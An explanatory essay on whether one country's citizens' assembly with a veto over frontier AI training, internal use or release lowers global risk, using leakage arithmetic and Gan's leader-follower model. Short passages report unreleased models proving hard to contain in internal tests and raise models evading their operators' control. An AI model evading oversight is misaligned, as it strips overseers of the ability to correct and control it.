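# Whether one country's citizen panel can lower global AI risk if rival countries keep building

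## What a national citizen panel could stop, and how risk could leak abroad

A citizen panel, more commonly called a citizens' assembly, is a group of residents chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population. Its members hear evidence, deliberate and decide. Ireland has held such panels on marriage equality and abortion, and France on climate policy and the end of life. Some scholars and campaigners now want one for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The strongest version of the idea would give the panel a national veto, a legal power to block or delay the training, internal use or release of frontier AI in its own country.

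A national panel's veto would apply only in its own country. The United States and Chinese governments have the most influence over frontier AI, and a panel in either country would have no authority over developers in the other. Critics expect blocked work to continue abroad, perhaps under less careful developers, so that the country with the panel gives up its position in AI and the world ends up no safer, or less safe. How far they are right depends on what the panel blocks, how much of that work moves elsewhere, and how dangerous it is there.

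### Selection by lottery

Choosing people by lottery is called sortition. Organisers gather a pool of volunteers and draw the panel from it. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025), a computer-science paper on how to run the draw, lists the usual aims: the panel should have the desired size, it should represent the population, and every volunteer should have a roughly equal chance of a seat.

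The second and third aims conflict because volunteers are not typical of the population. Suppose a group makes up a third of the population but only 100 of 1,000 volunteers, and the panel has 100 seats. To give the group its 33 seats, the organisers must offer each of its volunteers a one-in-three chance, against about one in thirteen for everybody else. Members also quit after the draw, which upsets the balance, and the paper's own contribution is a way to draw a panel that stays representative when this happens. An unbalanced advisory panel is a minor administrative problem, but if the panel could halt a very large investment, the imbalance would give the losing company its first ground for a legal challenge.

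A panel learns, deliberates and decides, usually over several weekends spread across a few months, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank. Its decisions are nearly always advisory. In Ireland, the recommendations go to a parliamentary committee, and the government need not accept them. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) cites an OECD count of close to 600 deliberations by randomly selected people over twenty years, and describes the Irish assemblies on marriage and abortion as famous successes. Even in those two cases, the constitution changed only after voters approved the change in a referendum.

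### What the panel would decide

AI companies currently decide which risks are acceptable, a judgement that a panel would take over. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the best current practice as relying on capability thresholds, where a company names a dangerous ability in advance and treats the risk as acceptable until a model reaches it. The paper finds that companies often leave out safety margins for errors in their own testing, and that methods for combining separate risks into one overall verdict remain underdeveloped. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI developers are trying to set the risk tolerances for their own products, whereas democratic institutions helped set them for nuclear systems, even during the Cold War.

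A citizen panel could decide how much danger is acceptable without measuring it. The blogger Xiyue (2026) makes this distinction in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, which splits AI governance into four jobs. Xiyue argues that assemblies are well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will bear for those values, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials should act within limits that an assembly has set beforehand. Afterwards, an assembly can review whether the institutions behaved legitimately.

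A veto over one particular model does not fit neatly into any of these jobs. The panel would need specialists to establish what the model can do, and would then have to decide whether that is tolerable, which is the sort of judgement Xiyue would give to citizens. The natural solution is for the panel to set the limit in advance and for a technical body to apply it. The veto also needs a default. If developers must wait for approval, a panel that sits for months delays even the models it approves by months, but if they may proceed unless the panel objects, a slow panel will often object too late.

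### The nearest proposals

Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, published a fuller plan of her own in August 2026. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* sets out a public consultation in three tiers, from fastest to slowest. In the first, AI companies would use their own chatbots, which already reach hundreds of millions of people, to ask the public what AI should do and what it should never do, and would produce an interim draft within months. In the second, people would deliberate together online, in real time and with AI facilitators, and correct that draft. The third consists of local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and ends in a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

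The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners invoke. She expects defectors to face other penalties, such as exclusion from joint safety research or from favourable chip-supply arrangements. National panels appear only in the last tier, where they feed into a global panel. In a second essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, which followed the September calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for a slower pace, Landemore and Tang (2026) again propose an assembly independent of national governments.

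One Project, an American non-profit organisation, wants citizen panels to have more power. Its *How to Make AI Serve the Public* would give lottery-chosen assemblies authority to set binding goals and limits, including "safety red lines", under an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Experts would turn the limits into standards, and existing governments would enforce them, partly through their control of the supply of advanced chips. The organisation cites polling in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels helping to set AI rules, though "helping to set" is much weaker than a veto. It accepts much of the critics' case, holding that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to rivals, and that no single country's rules can govern companies that operate everywhere. Leakage is part of the reason the most forceful of these proposals is international.

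The most concrete national scheme is American. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen citizens who would serve for two years after three months of briefing. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow, and a company would have to train its model to follow one of them to win federal contracts. A company that did without those contracts could ignore the council. The council would also have no say over whether a model should exist.

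Most demands for a binding national panel come from British campaigners. Pull the Plug, a group founded in late 2025, wants legally binding assemblies to decide how AI should be developed. It helped organise a London march that drew about 300 people at its peak. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* notes that earlier movements with similar demands have rarely made much progress. The marchers asked the government to "back binding Citizens' Assemblies on AI and implement their decisions" and called for a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). An earlier petition on the UK Parliament's website, *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, closed with 85 of the 10,000 signatures it needed to get a government response.

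No country has given a citizen panel binding power over frontier AI, but there are many weaker forms of public participation. Connected by Data's *Tim weeknotes* (2026) announces a collection of more than 80 case studies of public participation in AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 20 proposals from a university-run exercise with 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. According to Hannaert's *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (2026), about 65 Brussels residents are deliberating on digital technology this autumn and will send recommendations to the regional government. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly for the United Kingdom. At the United Nations level, Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* asks only that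 leaders make room to "hear, consider and engage with" the public's conclusions.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) sets out a scale for the transfer of power to democratic processes. At level 0 an authority decides alone. At level 1 the public informs the authority, at level 2 the public's decision takes effect unless the authority overrides it, and at level 3 the decision is binding. Level 4 adds an automatic trigger, such as a binding process every time a company is about to deploy a new model, and level 5 also hands over the design of the process. A national veto would sit at level 3, or at level 4 if ministers could not decline to convene the panel. The paper places Meta's Community Forums on AI at level 1, at least two levels below such a veto, and arguably also Anthropic's experiment in drawing up model principles with members of the public. It places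 Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind the company, at level 4, but the board's members are appointed and it was not designed to represent the public.

### Training, internal use and release

A veto could stop a model's training, internal use or public release. Training is the computation that produces the model by adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how it behaves. Internal use is whatever the developer then does with the model on its own machines, such as having it write software or run experiments to help develop its successor. Public release means selling access to outsiders or publishing the weights for anyone to download.

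Release is the easiest of the three to police because it happens in the open, and some writers would limit a veto to it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that a legitimate veto should cover the transfer and deployment of a technology but leave research and publication free, and that only credible, documented risks should trigger it. Its examples include autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and the mass surveillance of political opponents. These harms occur only when someone uses the technology, so keeping it from users prevents them.

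Some of the dangers people fear from frontier AI don't depend on a model being released. A developer barred from releasing a model still has the weights on its servers, where a foreign intelligence service can steal them or an employee can misuse them. If the model is prone to evading its operators' control, it can also do so inside the company. The developer can also keep using the model to build the next one, so a panel that blocks one release may face a stronger system at its next meeting.

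Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are reportedly debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A panel with power only over release could block every release and still leave such models inside the companies.

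A veto on internal use would go further, though the weights would still exist and inspectors would have to verify that nobody was running them. The law on internal use is unsettled even where AI regulation is most advanced. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the EU's AI Act, has argued that the Act's code of practice can be extended to internal deployment, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a campaign group's account of its work.

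Only a veto on training prevents the model from existing. It is also the hardest decision for the panel, which must rely on forecasts about a system that nobody has yet tested. That is difficult to reconcile with *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, which requires documented risk. The veto would also need a definition of frontier training, most likely a compute threshold, and developers would have a strong incentive to stay just under it.

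### How the danger could move

Climate economists use the term "leakage" when a factory escapes a carbon price by moving to a country without one. A citizen panel's veto on AI work could cause two kinds of leakage. Activity leakage is the share of the work stopped at home that is done abroad instead. Risk leakage is the rise in risk from developers abroad divided by the fall in risk at home. If risk leakage is 0.5, the added risk abroad cancels half of the reduction at home. If it is above 1, the veto raises global risk.

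Risk could leak abroad most directly if developers relocate. A developer barred from training a model at home can rent a data centre in another country or move the company there. Ovadya and colleagues mention this "jurisdictional arbitrage", or choosing the most convenient legal system, as one reason AI is hard to govern.

Foreign rivals can also grow even if no company relocates. Customers who cannot buy the blocked model may buy a foreign one, giving its developer revenue to buy more computing power. Researchers may leave a company that cannot train models for one that can, and investors may follow them. A ban on release would mainly send customers abroad, while a ban on training would free up researchers and money for rivals, and perhaps chips if export rules allow.

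If a panel slows domestic developers, a foreign developer that was a distant second may also see a chance to take the lead and speed up, and one way to speed up is to test less. This can raise the risk even if no engineers or customers cross a border. Landemore and Tang report that American companies and officials use a version of this argument, "If we slow down, China wins", as their main case against binding regulation.

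A veto could also slow developers abroad, because those who are behind learn from the leader. They read its papers, hire its former staff, train their own models on its models' answers, and save money by pursuing only the approaches it has shown to work. This spread of methods and results is called diffusion. If the leader stops, the followers have less to copy and must find out more for themselves, so they may slow down too. How much they lose depends on the stage at which the veto applies. A ban on release keeps the new model's answers away from imitators, while a ban on training leaves no new model to learn from. If the effect is large enough, risk leakage can be negative, meaning that the veto lowers risk abroad as well as at home.

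### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these effects combine. Every number in it is invented.

It uses cumulative hazard, which is the danger of catastrophe added up over a period, instead of probability because hazards from separate developers can be summed. Adding probabilities would double-count the futures in which two developers would each have caused a catastrophe. A total hazard *H* corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*), where e is about 2.718. The two are close for small numbers. For example, a hazard of 0.10 is a probability of about 9.5%.

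Suppose a veto removes 0.10 of hazard at home. Suppose also that foreign developers take up a share *s* of the stopped work, and that each unit of it is *k* times as dangerous abroad as at home. Hazard abroad then rises by 0.10 × *s* × *k*. Risk leakage is this rise divided by the 0.10 removed at home, which equals *s* × *k*.

| Share taken up abroad (*s*) | Relative danger (*k*) | Rise in hazard abroad | Change in global hazard | Risk leakage |
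|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.12 | +0.02 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.9 |

When *s* is 0.3 and *k* is 2, foreign developers are twice as dangerous as domestic ones, but the veto still lowers global hazard because they pick up less than half of the stopped work. If *s* is 0.6 instead, the veto raises global hazard. The veto breaks even when *s* equals 1/*k*, which is one half here. In the last row, nearly all of the work moves abroad, but global hazard still falls slightly because foreign developers are no more dangerous than domestic ones. Evidence that most of the work would move abroad is therefore not enough to show that a veto would backfire. A veto can backfire only if the work is more dangerous abroad or foreign developers add more work than the veto stopped.

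If all other sources of AI catastrophe contribute a hazard of 0.20, the total hazard without the veto is 0.30, which gives a 25.9% probability of catastrophe. The veto lowers that probability to 22.9% in the first case and raises it to 27.4% in the second.

The formula leaves out two of the effects described above. Hazard abroad rises by more than *s* × *k* if foreign developers respond to the veto by cutting corners on work they already planned, and by less if they slow down because there is less to copy. In the second case, where the veto raised global hazard, suppose that losing a leader to imitate cuts foreign hazard by 0.03. The net rise abroad is then 0.09, so the veto lowers global hazard by 0.01. The calculation also assumes that the veto removes the 0.10 permanently. A veto that only delays a model by a year removes less, unless somebody uses the year to make the model safer.

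Most of the dispute over a national veto is about *s* and *k*, which may well rise together. Work that leaves a country to escape a strict rule will tend to go where the rules are loose, which would raise *k* when *s* is high. But a careless developer that is two years behind may still not be very dangerous, because its models can do less.

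## The view that a national veto moves the danger to rival countries

Opponents of a national veto expect both *s* and *k* to be high, because a veto restrains only the developers who obey it, and others who may take less care would then take the lead. They also expect a country that steps back to lose influence over later rules, since the countries that build a technology have a large say in how the world governs it.

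### Who holds it

The argument is older than the current debate about slowing down. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the greatest risk from AI was Chinese dominance of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added a safety argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which was that a country with a comfortable lead can stop to fix a dangerous model, while a country in a close race can't. By that reasoning, a panel that gave up its country's lead would leave no country able to stop and make its models safe.

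The American government now takes much the same view. On 13 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", as Stanciuc reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). Trump said guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was milder, saying he wanted to hold AI companies accountable but also to stay ahead.

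Justin Boitano of the chipmaker Nvidia, which would lose chip sales in a slowdown, said that if the United States slows, "the rest of the world isn't going to slow down". Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing* quotes him and Brad Medairy of the defence contractor Booz Allen, who would prefer a global pause but thinks adversaries are moving too fast for one. The commentator Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

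Some Chinese statements support the premise that rivals would keep building. On 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, rejected the American calls to slow frontier research, saying "Development is paramount" (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026).

Anthropic, a company that now wants to slow down, makes the point about influence most clearly. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, it argues that democracies must lead because leaders "can shape the rules and norms that govern these systems". China is already competing for this influence. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reported in July that China had spent the year building a rival governance body while staff at American companies were asking Washington to help pace development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*,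 still maintains that declining to build AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but he wants models to improve more slowly. A person can therefore accept much of the objection and still favour restraint, provided that restraint doesn't use up the democracies' whole lead.

### OpenAI's "regulatory arbitrage"

OpenAI put a version of the argument to the White House on 13 March 2025, in a submission on the government's AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that one of China's strategic advantages was its ability to benefit from "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states". He argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so they burden only one side. He was objecting to the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year, and he wanted a federal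 law to override them. The same reasoning would apply to a national rule or a citizen panel, though he discussed neither.

The 2025 submission no longer represents OpenAI's position. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, backs mandatory national safety rules and calls for shared international standards on when development should slow or stop. He also endorses four Californian bills, including some that the company had previously declined to endorse, but still warns against a framework that ends up "driving innovation overseas". In a June 2026 blueprint for federal law, OpenAI also wrote that choices about the pace of AI belong in "democratic processes".

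### What the argument assumes

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the general belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds it in statements by Trump, Vice President Vance, OpenAI and Google. Abiri, a law professor, rejects the belief and identifies three assumptions behind it: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers considerably, and that a lead won without safeguards makes the country safer.

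The first assumption also creates a problem for opponents of a veto. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If followers copy that quickly, a leader that stops will soon lose its lead, but racing would also give followers much of what the leader gains. Some people who think the United States must keep building still question the third assumption. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the country can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the case that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated".

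Whether a veto backfires therefore depends heavily on how much a follower relies on copying, and on how both countries' risks change while it catches up. An economist has modeled this.

### Gan's model of a leader and a follower

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is mainly about how long a mutual pause could hold, but Li Gan of Texas A&M University first works out what happens when only the leading country restrains itself.

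The main input is compute, meaning chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. A developer divides it among serving customers, capability research and safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, defines "full speed" as the path a developer follows with its usual division of compute and no regulation. In the model, the usual division is half for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers, and total compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does.

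The capability index runs from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can automate machine-learning engineering, a milestone called the Automated Coder. At 1, it surpasses human scientists in every field. The takeoff period between 0 and 1 lasts 18 months at full speed. Progress accelerates during this period because better models speed up the research that produces their successors. The leader needs about 15 months to reach the halfway point and three more to reach 1.

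Safety research builds up a stock of safety knowledge, *S*, which keeps protecting later and stronger models. Hazard here is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

State hazard comes from running a model at a given level of capability, so it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model that may behave in unknown ways, so it builds up with each gain in capability. A year of safety research at the usual rate adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later level to 36% of what it would have been. A developer that slows down therefore reaches each level knowing more about safety, but it also spends more months there and builds up more state hazard.

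If the leader builds at full speed with no rival, its probability of catastrophe is 75%. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard behind that figure comes in the second half of the capability index, which the leader covers in the last three months.

The follower starts six months behind. Its progress has two sources:

follower's monthly progress = own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

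The second term is diffusion. In Gan's calibration, *δ* is 10.6%, so each month the follower closes about a tenth of the gap by copying. Copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

A follower six months behind doesn't catch a halted leader in six months. In this model it needs 12, because there is less to copy as the gap narrows. Gan's Proposition 1 gives the time for a simplified case in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *a*:

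catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*, where *u* = *δ* × initial gap / *a*

The ratio *u* compares the follower's gains from copying with those from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Suppose the follower starts 100 points behind, gains 3.4 points a month from its own research, and closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month by copying. It initially gains 16.6 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if that rate lasted. But copying yields only 6.6 points a month when half the gap remains, and almost nothing near the end, so the formula gives 12 months.

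The 12-month figure is an assumption in the model. Both it and the six-month lead come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. The group puts the raw US lead over China at four to eight months and guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan worked backwards to find how much copying would make those figures consistent, and nobody has measured the resulting 81%. In the simplified case, a four-month lead implies that copying supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead implies 58%.

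Proposition 2 covers a leader that slows instead of stopping. If the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, the follower never overtakes it. If it moves more slowly and both countries continue for long enough, the follower will overtake it. In the example, the threshold is 3.4 points a month. A leader moving at 5 points a month would stay ahead indefinitely, but its lead would shrink towards 12 points. If it then had to stop, the follower would catch it in about three months, so the slowdown would have used up nearly all the time the lead was meant to provide.

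In the full model, where research accelerates, the leader must use about 0.86% of its compute for capability research to be sure of staying ahead. If it uses only 0.5% for capability research and 25% for safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

### Ten policies with a rival racing

Gan then runs ten policies for the leading country while the follower keeps racing.

A compute floor fixes the shares of compute for capability and safety research throughout the takeoff period and leaves the rest for customers. A safety floor takes compute from customers to raise the safety share to 25%. A monthly risk ceiling slows development just enough to hold the hazard at a set level and moves the freed compute to safety research. An R&D-model lag limits researchers to a model from a fixed number of months earlier. A common research share applies one limit to all domestic developers and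 leaves the safety share at its usual 5%.

The results depend on when the danger ends. Under "first arrival", both countries' hazards stop once either country reaches 1 on the capability index. Under "independent closure", each country's hazard continues until that country reaches 1 itself.

| Leader's policy | Global catastrophe, first arrival (%) | Starting with leader (points) | Starting with follower (points) | Global catastrophe, independent closure (%) | Keeps the lead? | Shortest catch-up time (months) |
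|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest pause, with safety research (12 months) | 29 | 19 | 10 | 94 | Yes | 0.0 |
| Compute floors, best research share (5%) | 41 | 11 | 31 | 86 | Yes | 4.5 |
| Safety floor (25%) | 57 | 41 | 16 | 99 | Yes | 9.9 |
| Common research share, best for global survival (2.5%) | 57 | 24 | 33 | 83 | Yes | 2.9 |
| Compute floors, smallest share that keeps the lead (0.85%) | 67 | 4 | 64 | 67 | Yes | 0.0 |
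| Pause, all compute to customers (12 months) | 71 | 53 | 18 | 96 | No | 0.0 |
| Common research share, smallest that keeps the lead (0.85%) | 72 | 13 | 59 | 72 | Yes | 0.0 |
| Full-speed race | 80 | 67 | 13 | 99 | Yes | 9.9 |
| R&D-model lag | 87 | 51 | 36 | 97 | Yes | 3.9 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97 | 49 | 47 | 99 | Yes | 1.5 |

The leader and follower columns split the first-arrival figure by where the first catastrophe begins, with small differences from rounding. The leader's safety margin starts at 12 months, and the shortest catch-up time is the lowest value it reaches.

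The results for the risk ceiling and the R&D-model lag support the critics' warning. If the follower is ignored, the ceiling lowers the leader's probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the lag lowers it to 68%. But the global probability rises when the follower races, from 80% to 97% under the ceiling and to 87% under the lag.

Converting these percentages back into cumulative hazard gives the risk leakage. The ceiling removes about 0.34 of hazard at home and adds about 2.2 abroad, a leakage of between six and seven. The lag has a leakage of nearly three. The veto in the worked example backfired with a leakage of 1.2.

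All of the added risk in these runs comes from timing. No work or researchers move abroad, no customers change supplier, and the follower makes no extra effort in response to the leader's restraint.

### Why late slowing backfires

A risk ceiling hardly constrains a developer whose models are still weak, because the hazard is then low. It starts to bind late in the takeoff period, when the models are very capable and the monthly hazard is high. The leader then advances slowly through the most dangerous period, while the follower, which has no ceiling, reaches nearly the same level by copying. For months, two countries instead of one are running highly capable systems, and the second has learned about safety only half as fast. The follower's contribution to the global probability rises from 13 percentage points in the race to 47 under the ceiling.

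The R&D-model lag also slows the leader mainly near the end, because a model from several months ago is barely worse than the current one when progress is slow but much worse when progress is fast.

Compute floors spread the delay over the whole takeoff period. They slow the leader from the first month, when its models are still comparatively weak and give the follower less to copy. Safety knowledge and compute keep growing during the delay, which helps the leader through the later stages. With 5% of compute for research and 25% for safety, global risk falls to 41%. But cutting the research share further, to 0.85%, stretches the takeoff period to 47 months. The leader then causes almost none of the risk, but the follower has so much time to catch up that the total rises back to 67%.

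The best policy under first arrival is a complete stop at the beginning. A 12-month pause with safety research lowers global risk to 29% and the follower's contribution from 13 points to 10, so risk leakage is negative. While both countries are still at low capability, the follower loses most of what it was copying, and the leader restarts with four times as much compute.

A pause lowers global risk much less, only to 71%, if the developer uses it to serve customers. By Gan's formula, a year with all research compute moved to safety cuts later hazard by almost 90%, compared with about 40% for a year with no dedicated safety compute. A panel that could stop training but not decide how the idle chips were used might want the larger reduction and get the smaller one.

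### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The backfire depends most on the assumption that the leader's arrival ends the danger from the follower. Gan suggests that "a defensive intervention" might do this, but calls it a substantive assumption and not a result. The model has no mechanism for such an intervention. If the assumption holds, a leader that slows near the finish prolongs everyone's exposure. If it fails, the follower will eventually go through its own dangerous stretch anyway, and the leader's late slowing adds little risk. Under independent closure, where the assumption fails, the risk ceiling gives 99%, the same as the race, and the lag gives 97%.

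Independent closure doesn't help the case for a veto, because almost every other policy fails under it too. The 12-month pause lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%. The slowest policies, which looked poor under first arrival, have the two lowest probabilities, 67% and 72%. An opponent who uses this model to argue that late restraint is dangerous must therefore also believe that an American win would make Chinese AI safe.

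Gan also assumes that the follower's safety research yields half as much as the leader's. If it yielded as much, the 12-month pause under independent closure would leave a 62% risk instead of 94%. If the follower kept its lower yield but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. Gan doesn't report the ceiling or the lag with a safer follower, so it is unknown how much of the backfire would remain.

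The model also has the follower racing throughout. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in written testimony to Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence and want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and public services. Gao's remarks suggest that Chinese policymakers wouldn't slow down on request, but they could refuse without racing to the top of Gan's index.

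Two simplifications in Gan's model affect its result in opposite directions. The follower doesn't react to a veto, so the model leaves out the revenue, researchers and sense of opportunity that a veto might send abroad, all of which would make things worse. The leader doesn't react either, and keeps the same risk ceiling as the follower closes in. By contrast, the AI Futures Project, which favours a risk ceiling, would loosen it if China accelerated and would speed the United States up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

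The headline risks are guesses. The 75% and the 18 months come from figures that the AI Futures Project chose "for the sake of example", and Gan assumed that the hazard is concentrated in the second half. He describes the numbers as a scenario and says they don't prove a universal ranking of policies. The qualitative finding is more durable. A rule that slows the leading country when a copying rival is close behind and both have dangerous systems can make that country safer and the world less safe, even if no activity moves abroad.

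### When a panel should intervene

A panel that judged models one at a time would work much like a risk ceiling, approving the early models, which look tolerable, and blocking the later ones, which don't. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* requires documented evidence of harm before a veto, which would delay intervention further. Under Gan's first-arrival assumption, this late stage is the worst time to start slowing down.

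In the model, a panel does best when it acts at the beginning of the takeoff period, stops capability research completely, directs the compute to safety and lets work resume within a year. By the end of that year the follower has almost caught up, which leaves little room for error. The panel would also have to decide in advance. If the second half of the takeoff period takes three months, a panel that meets on weekends over several months could begin its hearings at the halfway point and finish after the leader had reached the top of the index. A trigger tied to the Automated Coder milestone would avoid this, as long as a technical body could tell when a developer had reached it.

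A one-sided pause sometimes works better if it starts later. When Gan stretches the full-speed takeoff period to 36 months, the best one begins almost 15 months in and leaves a 49% risk, against 87% for a race. A panel would have to choose when to pause without knowing which kind of takeoff it was in. The model also does not cover a veto before the Automated Coder. Members of the AI Futures Project give median forecasts for that milestone ranging from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether slowing aggressively today would help.

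Gan took his main inputs from the same group, but it disagrees with his ranking. The group wants most of the delay to come late, when going too fast is most dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. But it accepts that more time at lower capability might be better if rivals can easily steal or imitate the leader's models. That condition holds in Gan's calibration, where copying supplies most of the follower's early progress.

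Better security would therefore let a panel pause safely for longer. Halving the rate of diffusion extends the longest safe pause from 12 months to about 15 and lowers the risk after it from 29% to 18%. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which Gan uses to represent limits on its hardware, extends the pause to about 13.5 months and lowers the risk to 24%. He doesn't model what either measure would cost.

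These results all concern a panel in the leading country. In Gan's model, the leader learns nothing from the follower, so a veto in the follower's country would cause no risk leakage. But even if that veto removed the follower's hazard entirely, the leader would keep racing, and global risk would fall only from 80% to 75%.

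## The view that one country's restraint lowers global risk

In Gan's two-country model, an early pause by the leader lowered the risk from the follower too, though late restraint looked dangerous. People who favour one-sided restraint think effects like this are common. They expect a leader's pause to slow its imitators and give safety research time to catch up, and they doubt that a rival who also fears disaster would speed up to take advantage of the pause.

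### Less for followers to copy

American leads in AI have faded quickly despite a large advantage in resources. Abiri notes that the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. The gap between their models still shrank, which he attributes to falling costs, researchers changing employers, and openness. In 2023, developers made about two thirds of new foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on, available for anyone to use. Followers can also steal from leaders. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, while only level five would keep out the best-equipped state attackers.

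Both papers use these facts to argue that a lead isn't worth racing for. The same facts suggest that a leader who stops will slow its followers, but only if they depend on copying. Abiri gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that matched an OpenAI model in January 2025 after a training run that cost about $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for its American competitors (DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher). He credits this partly to algorithms that DeepSeek developed itself while American export rules kept it from getting the best chips. DeepSeek would still have had those algorithms if American developers had paused.

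Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the extreme case of copying among AI labs in one country, in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. All the labs then work from one shared frontier, so a lab that slows down also slows the others. No lab can get ahead, and each bears all the danger that its own research adds. In the model, the labs choose the same slow pace they would have agreed on together. Real copying takes time and labs keep some work private, so one lab's restraint slows the others less than it does in the model.

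### More time for safety research

Safety research often depends on developers being able to stop building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its models stay below the level of capability it knows how to handle. Much safety work consists of tests that show when a model is about to exceed that level, and these tests are of little use to a developer who can't stop.

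Faster progress also leaves less time at every stage. If a race makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives, so they learn less from it. Laws, treaties and institutional changes also take time, and faster AI progress does little to speed them up.

The usual reply is that safety researchers need powerful models to study and to use as assistants, so a pause in capabilities would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly accept this. Their argument about time fits a slowdown better than a complete stop, since researchers who study the same model for years will probably learn less from it each year. The benefit also stays in one country unless rivals adopt the findings. In Gan's two-country model with independent closure, the risk that remained after a 12-month pause fell by half when the rival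 adopted half of the findings.

### Whether racing is in a country's interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no country gains from racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. They begin by granting most of what supporters of a race believe, including that AGI could come soon and could give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate every other country.

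Supporters see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would be better off if neither raced, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from payoffs that fit this view and then revise them twice. Each number below is the payoff to the country in the first column.

| The country | Its rival | Supporters' view | With the dangers of a race | With doubts about dominance |
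|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

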